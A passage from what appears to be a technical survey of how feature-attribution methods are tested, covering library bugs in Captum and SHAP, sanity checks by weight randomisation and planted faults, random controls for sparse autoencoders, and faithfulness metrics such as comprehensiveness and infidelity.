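Here wᵢ is the feature's weight on the logit of class i, and n is the number of classes. In the example, the weights of a change from (1, 0) to (½, −½) and those of c from (1, 1) to (0, 0). DeepLIFT then gives a score of ½ to a and 0 to c for class 1.

Lee and colleagues found that Captum did the reverse, applying a normalisation step when the user asked about probabilities and omitting it when the user asked about logits. The error was 62.9 for probabilities, 0.991 for logits, and 0.000 for logits with the normalisation. The 0.991 does not by itself indicate a bug, because c raises z₁ and an explanation of z₁ alone should credit c.

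An error of 62.9 means that features with no effect typically score about 8, although the probability can change by at most 1. The standard deviation across the five trials was 80.5, so a few extreme scores probably dominate the average. These extreme scores may come from the Rescale ratio, which the paper defines for functions with a single input. A softmax probability depends on all the logits, so it can change a lot while its own logit barely changes, which makes the ratio very large.

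The problem was visible only on the hand-built network. The other methods all had an error of 0.000 on it, which ruled out the model and the metric as causes. On the trained networks, DeepLIFT's error was 0.002, lower than Integrated Gradients' 0.006, so nobody would have suspected a bug.

Captum has since removed the normalisation step that Lee and colleagues identified as a bug. In the source code published by June 2026, the softmax rule returns the ratio without the normalisation, but this doesn't make the common features' scores zero. In the example, the ratio for class 1 is 0.231/2, so a and c would each get about 0.116. The code doesn't normalise logits either, so users who want the published method still have to choose the logits as the target, compute the attributions for every class and subtract the average.

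Sample code can lead users to the wrong target too. According to the instructions for Kundaje Lab's original *DeepLIFT* software, users with a softmax classifier should set the target layer to −2, which selects the logits. The example below the instructions sets it to −1, the last layer. Someone who copied it for a softmax classifier would explain the probabilities instead of the logits.

### One name, several programs

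According to Kundaje Lab, two other implementations, DeepExplain and DeepSHAP, match DeepLIFT's Rescale rule exactly on networks made of linear layers, convolutions and single-input functions such as ReLU. They differ when a network multiplies two of its own values, as attention layers do. Suppose a network computes y = g · x, where g is a gate that controls how much of x passes through. The output is 2 when g = 1 and x = 2, and 0 at a baseline of zeros. The table applies the rules to this example, as Kundaje Lab describes them.

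| Implementation | Score for x | Score for g | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepExplain (ordinary gradient) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| DeepSHAP (splits the credit) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Poerner and colleagues (gate treated as a fixed weight) | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The version of DeepLIFT by Poerner and colleagues was among the most effective methods in their 2018 benchmark on language tasks. That result supports their treatment of gates as much as it supports DeepLIFT, and it may not hold for DeepSHAP. Captum's 2026 code splits the credit as DeepSHAP does. None of these libraries offers RevealCancel, so they all have Rescale's weakness.

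A library can also apply the wrong rule to a layer it doesn't recognise. *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations*, part of the documentation for the genomics toolkit tangermeme, explains that most implementations keep a list of non-linear operations and replace the gradient only for those. Any other non-linear layer keeps its ordinary gradient, which makes the attributions wrong. Captum's list includes softmax, ReLU, GELU and nine other layer types, but not SiLU, a common alternative to ReLU. Captum skips unlisted layers without raising an error, but it stops with an explanatory message when a network reuses a listed layer in a way that breaks the calculation.

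Updates can also introduce faults. A bug report for Captum describes a change between versions 0.5.0 and 0.6.0 in how the program passes gradients between functions. The developers adapted the rule for ReLU and similar layers, but apparently not the rule for max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small region of a picture. The max pooling rule kept reading only the first entry of its input, which had been the whole gradient but was now just part of it. The 2026 code uses the whole gradient again. If a benchmark names its library but not the version, readers cannot tell whether such a fault affected the results.

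### KernelSHAP's sample budget

On the hand-built conflict network, KernelSHAP had an error of 0.470 and Shapley sampling 0.055. Both estimate Shapley values, so the mismatch between those values and the answer key affects them equally. If KernelSHAP's estimates are right on average, at least 0.415 of its error is due to imprecise estimation.

Captum defaults to 25 samples for both KernelSHAP and Shapley sampling, but defines a sample differently for each. In KernelSHAP, a sample is one run of the model with some features switched off. In Shapley sampling, it is one random order of adding the features, which takes about 20 runs for the 20 features of the conflict data. By default, KernelSHAP therefore gets 25 runs and Shapley sampling gets about 500.

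Lee and colleagues do not report their sample counts. If they kept the defaults, KernelSHAP fitted 20 scores to 25 runs. That is enough for a linear model, and KernelSHAP's error on the weighted sum was 0.000. On a model with conflicts, each run also contains effects that no linear fit can reproduce, and 25 runs are too few to average them out. The results on ten features are consistent with this. KernelSHAP's error was somewhat higher than Shapley sampling's on interactions (0.128 compared with 0.073), but much higher on AND (0.355 compared with 0.010), which is far from linear.

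The default is therefore the most likely explanation for the gap, though nobody has confirmed it. Lee and colleagues instead attribute KernelSHAP's poor results to its reliance on a linear model. That is a fair criticism of LIME, but KernelSHAP would be exact if it ran on every feature set, so non-linearity causes errors only because it runs on a small sample of those sets.

A tester could easily check this by raising KernelSHAP's sample count to 500 and 5,000 and comparing its scores with the exact Shapley values. Those values take only four runs per pair of features, because each pair in the conflict network contributes separately to the output. If the scores don't approach the exact values as the sample count rises, the code is at fault. The SHAP library's own version of KernelSHAP has a much larger default sample count, twice the number of features plus 2,048, which is 2,088 for the conflict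 data. With default settings, the same method could therefore do badly in one library and well in the other.

### The completeness check

Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and Shapley values should all satisfy completeness, which means that the attributions sum to the change in output from the baseline. Checking this sum is a quick way to test the code without knowing the correct attributions in advance, and any gap shows how far the calculation is off.

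Take f = ReLU(x − 9) at x = 10 with a baseline of 0. The output rises from 0 to 1, so the only feature should get a score of 1. The slope is 0 up to x = 9 and 1 beyond it. Integrated Gradients multiplies the distance of 10 by the average slope, and the result depends on where the software measures the slope:

- Five steps measured at their midpoints use x = 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The slope is 0 at all of them (software generally sets it to 0 at the kink), so the score is 0.
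- Five steps measured at their right ends use x = 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. One slope in five is 1, so the score is 2.
- Fifty steps measured at their midpoints include five points above 9. The average slope is 0.1, so the score is 1.

The check returns errors of −1, 1 and 0. The user can see from these that five steps are too few, which would be hard to guess from the attribution alone.

Captum calls this error the convergence delta and returns it only if the user turns on return_convergence_delta, which is off by default. Captum's *Layer Attribution* documents the same default for layer conductance, a relative of Integrated Gradients for hidden layers, and a default of 50 steps. SHAP's explainers for deep networks and decision trees have a similar option, check_additivity, which is on by default and raises an error if the sums disagree. SHAP's default is safer because people who don't know about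 the check are most likely to need it.

The check had already pointed to a problem with Captum's softmax rule in 2020. A bug thread, reposted by Lightrun as *pytorch captum large deeplift delta with bert explicit softmax init*, concerns DeepLIFT on BERT, a language model with a softmax in every attention layer. One user's attributions missed the required sum by 1,294,020. A different normalisation reduced the difference to −8.5, and the user reported that the attributions then made much more sense and ranked the words much as Integrated Gradients did. Another participant got matching sums only by treating the softmax like any other non-linear function, as Captum's code now does.

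The check constrains only the total, so a wrong attribution can pass it. Dividing the change in output equally among all the features would pass for every model. The scores of about 0.116 for a and c in the softmax example would also pass, although c has no effect, as would the attribution that omits i₁ in the example that takes the smaller of two inputs. KernelSHAP forces its scores to add up however few samples it uses, so the check could not have detected its error on the conflict data.

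Failing the check doesn't always indicate a fault either, because the check applies only to methods that guarantee completeness. Feature ablation does not guarantee it. Its scores for the product x₁ · x₂ add up to twice the output, but they are correct by the method's definition.

### Silent faults in the testing code

The testing pipeline is software too, and its bugs can produce results that look normal. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, give examples from their own evaluation of language models. They were testing whether five safety benchmarks measure what they claim to. To do this, they altered the questions and checked whether the scores of two models changed only when they should. They published the faults that they found in their code along the way:

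- One alteration changed the style of the answer labels, but wrote the new style to a field that the scoring program never read. On two benchmarks, the models received the original question in 100% of cases. A check of the older code that displayed the questions had put this rate at 0.2% and 1.8%.
- A program for extracting answers from free text could read only 44% of one model's answers and marked the rest as wrong.
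- One model scored 0.99 on a test of stereotyping, which looked like near-perfect fairness. The code had marked the stereotyped sentence in each pair as the correct answer, so the score meant the opposite.
- On a test of truthfulness, the software always listed the correct answers first, and a model got a perfect score.
- On a test of toxic language, the scoring program looked for two particular words among a model's 50 most likely next words. Usually neither was there, and the program fell back on the more common label. Changes to the wording then appeared to have exactly zero effect.

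The team introduced the last fault while repairing the first, and noticed it only by looking at the individual probabilities after a rerun. The case shows that a pipeline can produce a plausible number while measuring something other than what was intended. Because this was a single case study with 200 questions per benchmark, it doesn't show how common such faults are.

Pipelines for testing explanations can have the same faults. If a perturbation metric masks a copy of the input but runs the model on the original, every feature appears to have no effect. If the relevant feature is always in the first column and the program breaks ties by column order, a method that returns all zeros gets a perfect ranking. The published benchmark Compare-xAI had a fault of this kind, since it left LIME's zero out of its averages.

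Li and colleagues propose that anyone who repairs scoring code should inspect individual outputs and add a test that fails on the old version. Anyone running a known-answer test can also submit the answer key as if it were an explanation. The key should get a perfect score, and the same key with its features shuffled should score much lower. If either check fails, the fault is in the testing code, because no attribution method was involved.

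## Tests that alter the model or its training data

Testers can also look for faults in an explanation method without knowing the right attribution for any input, which lets them use ordinary trained networks. They make a change whose effect on the model they know, then check whether the explanation responds as it should. For example, a network's explanations should change if testers overwrite everything it has learned, but should stay the same if they store the data differently without changing any prediction.

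### Overwriting the weights

Most early tests used image classifiers, where attributions appear as heat maps over the pixels, called saliency maps. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, warned that people judge these maps by their looks. An edge detector ignores the model, yet its output looks very similar to some popular saliency maps.

Their weight randomisation test computes a map for a trained network, replaces some of the weights with random numbers, and computes the map again for the same picture. The cascading version randomises the layer nearest the output first and works down until no learned weights remain. The team showed 17 stages of this process for Inception v3, a network trained on the ImageNet photo collection. Another version randomises one layer at a time and leaves the rest intact. The team compared the maps by rank correlation, with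 and without the signs of the scores, and by visual measures such as the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

The plain gradient changed as it should when the network was randomised, and so did GradCAM, which builds a coarse heat map from the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values at each ReLU during the backward pass, did not change however much of the network was randomised. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM and Guided Backpropagation maps, also failed.

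Integrated Gradients and gradient × input had mixed results. Their maps still showed the outline of a bird after several stages of randomization. The rank correlation stayed high when computed on absolute values, but with signs included it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

A picture with four pixels, two black (0) and two white (1), illustrates the reason. Suppose the slopes are 0.3, −0.5, 0.8 and −0.2 before randomisation, and −0.4, 0.1, −0.6 and 0.5 afterwards. Gradient × input gives (0, 0, 0.8, −0.2) before and (0, 0, −0.6, 0.5) after. If the signs are dropped, both maps rank the pixels in the same order. The black pixels get zero whatever the weights are, which keeps the unsigned maps similar. With signs, the ranking is reversed, and over many random draws the correlation would average zero. The test result for these methods therefore depends on whether the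 tester keeps the signs.

Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels, although its accuracy on new pictures was no better than chance. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. The gradient and GradCAM maps differed substantially, but Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit. Some similarity between the maps is legitimate, because a network that memorises pictures of digits also has to use the digits.

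### Shifting the input

The opposite kind of test makes a change that should have no effect. Suppose the lender in the earlier loan example stores income as its difference from 3 and adds 6 to the formula to compensate: score = 2 × (income − 3) + 6 − debt. An applicant with an income of 3 and a debt of 2 still gets a score of 4. But the stored income is now 0, so gradient × input gives it a contribution of 0 instead of +6.

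Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, did the same with handwritten digits. Their network had three layers of 1,024 ReLU units and an accuracy of 98.3%. They shifted the pixel values from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 0, and adjusted the constants in the first layer to cancel the shift:

b₂ = b₁ − wᵀm

Here w is a unit's weights, b₁ and b₂ are its biases before and after the change, and m is the shift. Both networks give the same output for every image.

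The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation gave identical maps for the two networks, but gradient × input did not. Integrated Gradients gave different maps with a baseline of zeros, because zero means black in one encoding and white in the other. The maps matched when the team used the darkest pixel value in each dataset as the baseline. Even with that baseline, the maps differed when the team added a checkerboard pattern to the pictures instead of a single number, and the checkerboard appeared in the heat map.

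The baseline setting causes the failure here. Integrated Gradients uses the difference between the input and the baseline, so adding the same shift m to both leaves the attributions unchanged for any m, even the checkerboard. Anyone who changes how a program prepares its data should therefore check that the baseline still represents what it did before.

Passing the uniform-shift test is also weak evidence. An edge detector would pass, because adding the same number to every pixel leaves the differences between neighbouring pixels unchanged. Guided Backpropagation also passes, although it fails weight randomisation.

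### Four planted faults

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted faults that a developer might face and checked whether 15 attribution methods revealed them. Three of the four experiments used small networks that classified pictures of animals, digits or clothing. The fourth, which tested reinitialised weights, used VGG-16, a network trained on ImageNet.

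| Planted fault | How the team planted it | Did attributions reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious cue | All birds on a sky background, all dogs in a bamboo forest | Yes: the maps highlighted the background |
| Wrong labels | 10% of training labels flipped | No: maps for the same picture with a right and a wrong label had an SSIM of 0.73 to 0.99 |
| Reinitialised weights | Random weights from the top layer down | Not with Guided Backpropagation and related methods, which ignored the upper layers |
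| Out-of-distribution inputs | Pictures of clothing given to models trained on other data | Not reliably by eye, though the pixel rankings usually differed |

The network with the spurious cue reached 97% accuracy on backgrounds without any animals, so it had clearly learned the shortcut. The scores for the maps are harder to interpret. Thirteen methods had an SSIM of 0.44 to 0.70 against an ideal map with all the importance on the background, and two variants of SmoothGrad had less than 0.08. The team also used a more lenient reference, built partly from each method's own map of the empty background. Every method scored at least 0.78 against it, and one of the two SmoothGrad variants rose from 0.075 to 0.98. An edge detector would probably do well against this reference too, since the edges in the background are the same with or without a dog in front.

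Similar heat maps for right and wrong labels may be correct, because a heat map shows only where the important pixels are, and a network may use the same part of a dog whether it has memorised the label "dog" or "bird". Heat maps may therefore be unsuitable for finding mislabelled examples.

For the clothing images, the result depends heavily on the measure. Gradient maps from a model trained on clothing and from VGG-16 had an SSIM of 0.57, which counts as moderate visual similarity, but a rank correlation of −0.002. For Integrated Gradients, the figures were 0.67 and −0.002. A developer who only looked at the maps could easily miss that the two models' pixel rankings were unrelated.

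The team also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. They saw predictions with one of three kinds of heat map and rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. Across the three kinds of map, the median ratings were 2, 2 and 3 for the model with the spurious cue, compared with 4, 4 and 3 for the sound model. Participants clearly rejected the models with the other faults, but mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong.

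### Cues the user does not suspect

The researchers in the bird-and-dog test knew to look at the background. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether attributions would alert someone who did not know what to look for. In X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, they planted one of three cues in a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. These cues work like the trigger word in XAI-Units, but in images.

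Before explaining each model, the team checked its behaviour by adding the cue to pictures the model had not assigned to the planted class and counting how many switched to that class. They labelled a model spurious if more than 85% switched, and normal if fewer than 10% did for every cue and class. The table gives the SSIM for the hospital tag.

| Maps compared | Gradient, hands | Guided Backprop., hands | Gradient, dogs | Guided Backprop., dogs |
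|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious model on tagged pictures, and an ideal map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Normal model on tagged pictures, and the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Spurious and normal models, both on untagged pictures | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.64 |

A map that highlights the tag is poor evidence that the model uses it. The scores in the second row are nearly as high as those in the first, although the normal models ignore the tag and the spurious models rely on it. On the dog photographs, the normal model's gradient map was closer to the ideal map than the spurious model's was. Part of the problem may be SSIM, which can be high for two maps that are mostly blank.

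The third row represents a developer who has only untagged pictures. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal the cue. But on their scale, values of 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak similarity, so the gradient maps of the two hand models did differ. A developer could not use this difference without a normal model for comparison. The table also doesn't show how similar the maps of two separately trained normal models would be. When the cue was a blurred background, all the methods performed poorly even if the tester knew about it.

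The team then had 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, rate dog-breed classifiers from 1 to 5. Only some were told about possible spurious cues. Those not told gave the spurious model a median rating of 3 with SmoothGrad and 4 with no explanation, so they were more cautious with SmoothGrad but did not reject the model. Even among those told, the median with SmoothGrad was 3. Only participants using TCAV rejected the model, with a median of 2. Unlike an attribution method, TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user names, so the user has to think of the tag first.

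A developer who already suspects a cue can add it to other pictures and count how many predictions change, as the team did. This check is more direct than any heat map. Attributions would be most useful for cues that nobody suspects, but they did worst on those cues in this study.

### What a randomisation result means

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the 2018 result partly reflects the choice of pictures. A handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so a correct map of a trained network highlights the digit. For the same reason, an untrained network may also respond mostly to the digit, in which case the two maps would be similar even if the method worked perfectly.

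They therefore designed tasks where a trained network's correct map should differ from an untrained network's. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to pictures of digits, then trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. Both networks reached 99% accuracy. In another task, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, only one of which determined the label. On these tasks, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant object, gave visibly different maps for trained and untrained networks, and did as well as the plain gradient.

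Their evidence consists of example maps judged by eye, a practice the 2018 study warned against. This evidence also doesn't fully rule out a fault in Guided Backpropagation. The method could respond to differences in the lower layers, which is enough to tell a trained network from an untrained one, and still ignore the upper layers, as it did in the 2020 tests.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the weight-randomisation test conflicts with a test that covers parts of a picture with blurred patches and measures the effect on the prediction. In the blurring test, Guided Backpropagation and several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients. Under weight randomisation, Guided Backpropagation scored well below all three. Several of the researchers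 had helped to invent LRP, so they had an interest in the outcome, but their main arguments are mathematical and anyone can check them.

One argument concerns SSIM. For two patches A and B with means μ, variances σ² and covariance σ_AB, it is

SSIM = [(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] · [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

where C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the second factor shrinks to almost nothing. The test treats low similarity as success, so a random number generator would get one of the best possible scores. Gradients in deep ReLU networks look much like noise, which helps to explain why they do so well. Running a method twice on the unaltered model would expose a random number generator, but not a gradient, whose noisy pattern is the same each time.

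They also argue that randomising the top of a network leaves much of its behaviour in place. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the output cannot depend on it, whether the upper layers are trained or random, so a faithful map gives the lake a score near zero in both cases. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When the team randomised single layers in one such network, ResNet-34, its scores for the 1,000 classes were still clearly correlated with the original scores. A faithful explanation should therefore change only partly, as the model did.

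*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposed two repairs to the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). Smooth MPRT uses sampling to reduce the influence of noise. Instead of measuring similarity, Efficient MPRT randomises the whole network and checks whether the explanation becomes more complex. It assumes that a random network has a more disordered explanation than a trained one. An edge detector would fail because its output stays the same, and a map that was already pure noise could hardly become more complex. A workshop version, *Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2023), reports that the repairs make the test more reliable. But a rise in complexity does not show whether the original map pointed to the right pixels.

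Researchers have continued to use the original tests. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both randomisation tests to networks that locate objects in images. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the cascading test without signs to a new image model, and took the low similarity of the maps as evidence that they show which parts of an image the model uses. Given the work of Binder and colleagues, that inference is too strong, because noisy maps would also have low similarity.

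A pass means only that the explanation depends in some way on the weights. Sarpong and Commey call the tests necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass and still be useless for a practical task. A failure is serious if the model's outputs changed a lot and the correct explanation should have changed with them, as in the tasks of Yona and Greenfeld. Otherwise, the explanations before and after the change may be similar because of the pictures or the layers that the tester left intact. The size of the drop in similarity is not a sound basis for ranking methods.

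### Random controls for language models

Since at least 2023, researchers have applied the same logic to tools that describe what a language model's internal signals represent. These tools do not score input features, but researchers can still ask whether their explanations depend on what the model has learned.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that rewrites a model's internal signals using a few active units from a very large set. Researchers hope that each unit, called a latent, represents one recognisable concept. To score a latent, a second language model reads passages that activate it and writes a description, then uses that description to judge whether marked tokens in other passages also activate it.

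The team trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised copies of them. Some copies had entirely random weights that matched the mean and variance of the trained ones, and others kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token. The team also used the models' weights from before training. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh noise in place of each token's embedding, so that no token had a stable representation.

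In the largest model, the description scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The gap was wider in the smallest model, where the randomised networks scored lower. These results come from 100 latents per autoencoder. Heap and colleagues cite two earlier comparisons that found clearer differences. Bricken and colleagues reported in 2023 that description scores separated trained from random single-layer transformers. Karvonen and colleagues reported in 2024 that sparse autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from chess games with trained transformers than with random ones.

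Latents from the randomised networks tended to respond to only one or a few tokens. A description such as "the word *river*" is accurate for such a latent and easy to check, so it gets a high score even though the network has learned nothing. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. The autoencoders may therefore have described the random networks correctly, and the mistake is to treat a high score as evidence of learned computation. Heap and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely include randomised models and measure how abstract the latents are.

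*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes a broader version of this argument. Its title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. According to the paper, attribution methods and several other tools can likewise produce plausible explanations of random networks. It proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty and testing it against specific alternative accounts of what the model does.

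A good measure should easily distinguish a trained network from a fully random one, so some researchers now use controls that resemble the real explanation more closely. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a test designed to answer Heap and colleagues. The test swaps groups of internal features that supposedly represent a concept, such as a US state, and compares the effect with that of swapping random groups of the same size from the same layers, so the groups differ only in whether they match the concept. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) calls a similar control common practice. Each time the researchers switch off a set of components, they also switch off ten random sets of equal size and average the results. The random sets may include some of the targeted components, which makes the comparison slightly harder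 to pass.

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies several controls to probes, small classifiers that predict a label from a model's internal signals. Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed near chance, so the real probes had found some genuine pattern. Another control predicted the label from the scenario's words alone. The real probes beat it in most layers of three models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, but not in every model and layer. Where they did not, the scenario's wording may explain the probe's success. The shuffled-label control cannot detect this, because shuffling also breaks the link between the words and the labels.

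## Scores for cases where the right explanation is unknown

A developer with an ordinary trained model has no known correct explanation to compare against, and usually no planted fault to look for. Pipelines such as ferret and Quantus provide numerical scores for such cases. The scores work for almost any model, but each measures something narrower than a reader would expect from its name.

### Removing and keeping the top tokens

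Suppose a classifier gives the sentence "A wonderful film" a probability of 0.95 of being positive, and an attribution method ranks "wonderful" first. Without that word the probability is 0.60, and with that word alone it is 0.88. If f is the probability of the predicted class, x the sentence and r the top-ranked tokens, then

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r) = 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone) = 0.95 − 0.88 = 0.07

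Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are both proxies for faithfulness. High comprehensiveness suggests that the explanation identified the tokens the model relied on, and low sufficiency suggests that those tokens are enough to produce the prediction.

The scores depend on how many tokens count as top-ranked. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) points out that a separate cut-off for each dataset makes scores incomparable between datasets. It therefore averages over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens, as the creators of the ERASER benchmark had proposed in 2020. In ferret, Attanasio and colleagues average over ten thresholds:

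average comprehensiveness = (1/10) · Σ_k [f(x) − f(x without r_k)], for k = 10%, 20%, …, 100%

If removing two words from the example lowered the probability to 0.40, the average over the two cut-offs would be (0.35 + 0.55)/2 = 0.45. Sufficiency works the same way.

Before ranking the tokens, ferret discards those with negative scores. This explains why one version of Integrated Gradients came first on one faithfulness metric and last on another for the sentence "Great movie for a great nap!" It had given all seven tokens negative scores, so there was nothing to remove and its comprehensiveness was 0.00. The formula cannot produce its published sufficiency of 1.00, because the model's probability for the full sentence was only 0.92. The software probably fills in 1.00 when no tokens are left. The method therefore came last because of how ferret handles negative scores, and its last place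 is little evidence of how well it ranked the words.

Other papers define the same names differently. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, use normalised versions, for which higher is better in both cases:

S = 1 − max(0, f(x) − f(r alone))

normalised sufficiency = (S − S₀) / (1 − S₀)

normalised comprehensiveness = max(0, f(x) − f(x without r)) / (1 − S₀)

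S₀ is the value of S for an input of all zeros. If the classifier gives that input a probability of 0.50, S₀ is 0.55, and the example scores 0.84 for sufficiency and 0.78 for comprehensiveness. Figures from two papers are directly comparable only if both use the same version.

### Infidelity, sensitivity and concentration

Infidelity tests whether the attributions predict how the output responds to random changes. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, give the formula

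infidelity = E[(β · Σᵢ Iᵢaᵢ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

where I is the random change, aᵢ is the attribution of feature i, and E is the average over many changes. The constant β rescales the attributions to fit the observed changes as well as possible:

β = E[Σᵢ Iᵢaᵢ · (f(x) − f(x − I))] / E[(Σᵢ Iᵢaᵢ)²]

Infidelity can penalize correct contributions because its formula requires scores per unit of change. In the loan model from the introduction, score = 2 × income − debt, an applicant with an income of 3 and a debt of 2 has a gradient of (2, −1) and contributions of (6, −2). Suppose the test lowers income by 1 in half of the trials and debt by 1 in the other half. The score falls by 2 or rises by 1, as the gradient predicts, so the gradient's infidelity is 0. With the best β, 0.35, the contributions predict a fall of 2.1 or a rise of 0.7, so their infidelity is 0.05. Dividing each contribution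 by the feature's distance from the baseline (6/3 and −2/2) removes the error.

Sensitivity measures how far the explanation can move when the input changes slightly:

max-sensitivity = max ‖a(x) − a(y)‖, over all y within a distance r of x

Gevaert and colleagues set r to 0.1 and approximated the maximum with 50 random samples. Low values indicate robustness, but an explanation that never changes gets a perfect score of 0 regardless of the model's output.

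Two further metrics measure how many features an explanation spreads its scores over. According to Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, sparsity counts the features whose importance exceeds a threshold, and the Gini index measures how concentrated the scores are. With the d absolute scores sorted from smallest to largest, the usual formula for the Gini index is

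Gini = Σᵢ (2i − d − 1) · |a|₍ᵢ₎ / (d · Σᵢ |a|₍ᵢ₎)

The Gini index is 0 for four equal scores and 0.45 for the scores 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7. Its maximum for a sentence of d tokens is 1 − 1/d, so longer sentences can reach higher values. The sparsity of the four unequal scores is 1 with a threshold of 0.2 and 4 with a threshold of 0.05. Neither metric uses the model, so an explanation that put all its weight on a randomly chosen token would get the highest possible Gini index.

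| Metric | Property it stands for | Better score |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Faithfulness | Higher |
| Sufficiency, as a drop in probability | Faithfulness | Lower |
| Infidelity | Faithfulness | Lower |
| Max-sensitivity | Robustness | Lower |
| Sparsity, as a count | Complexity | Lower |
| Gini index | Complexity | Higher |

### Why removal can mislead

A text classifier learns from complete texts. When a test removes half the words, the model receives a fragment unlike its training data (an out-of-distribution input). Its predicted probability may fall because the missing words mattered or because the model responds erratically to fragments, and the score does not separate these two causes.

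Repetition in the text can also lower comprehensiveness. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, treated the top-ranked 10% of tokens in film reviews as the explanation. Their classifier's average confidence was 85.8% with only those tokens and 77.7% without them. Both figures could occur with a correct explanation, because the writer's opinion usually appears in several places in a long review.

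Repetition can also make two faithfulness metrics give conflicting scores to a correct explanation. Suppose a review contains "wonderful" and "superb", and either word alone is enough for the prediction. An explanation that ranks "wonderful" first scores well on sufficiency (about 0) because keeping only that word preserves the prediction. It scores poorly on comprehensiveness (also about 0) because the prediction still holds when "wonderful" is removed and "superb" remains.

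Such disagreements can change which method ranks first. In *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) scored three attribution methods with two faithfulness metrics, and the plain gradient ranked first on one and last on the other. Gevaert and colleagues found low correlations between most of the metrics they compared on images. Methods that score whole regions did better than methods that score single pixels on some metrics and worse on others.

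For images, the test also needs something to put in place of the removed pixels. The usual metric, called deletion or pixel-flipping, is the average output as the top-ranked pixels disappear one after another:

deletion = (1/L) · Σ_k f(x with the top k pixels replaced), for k = 1, …, L

A lower value is better. Gevaert and colleagues replaced at most 15% of the pixels and tried three replacements. The average colour leaves pixels that already had that colour unchanged, and a large uniform patch can preserve the outline of what it covers. Random noise destroys the outline but adds a grain that ordinary photographs lack. Blurring looks more natural but may leave the object recognisable.

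On ImageNet, deletion scores had a correlation of 0.87 between replacing pixels with the average colour and replacing them with a blur. For insertion, which adds the top-ranked pixels to a blank picture, the correlation between average colour and noise was only 0.54. Gevaert and colleagues conclude that different replacements generally provide redundant information. However, they averaged these correlations over the attribution methods, so the figures show whether the same images score well, not whether the same method ranks first. Their result is therefore compatible with the finding in *Quantus* that changing the replacement can change the ranking of methods. The Quantus software lets users supply their own replacement, and Hedström and colleagues added warnings to make them think about the choice.

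### Raising the score without changing the explanation

Hsia and colleagues showed how far a score can rise even when the explanation doesn't improve. They added a second network to an existing classifier to detect whether an input is a complete text, only the tokens in the explanation, or the text without those tokens. The combined system returns the classifier's usual answer for complete texts. Its confidence in the predicted class is 100% for the explanation alone and 0% for the remaining text.

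On film reviews, comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89 for attention weights (the weights a language model uses to combine information from different tokens), from 0.26 to 0.83 for Integrated Gradients and from 0.38 to 0.82 for LIME. The classifier's accuracy measure stayed at 92.4. Randomly chosen tokens went from 0.01 to 0.65, well above what any real method achieved without the detector. (The paper prints the same figures for random tokens on a second dataset, BoolQ, so one set may be a copying error. The comparison would hold on either dataset.)

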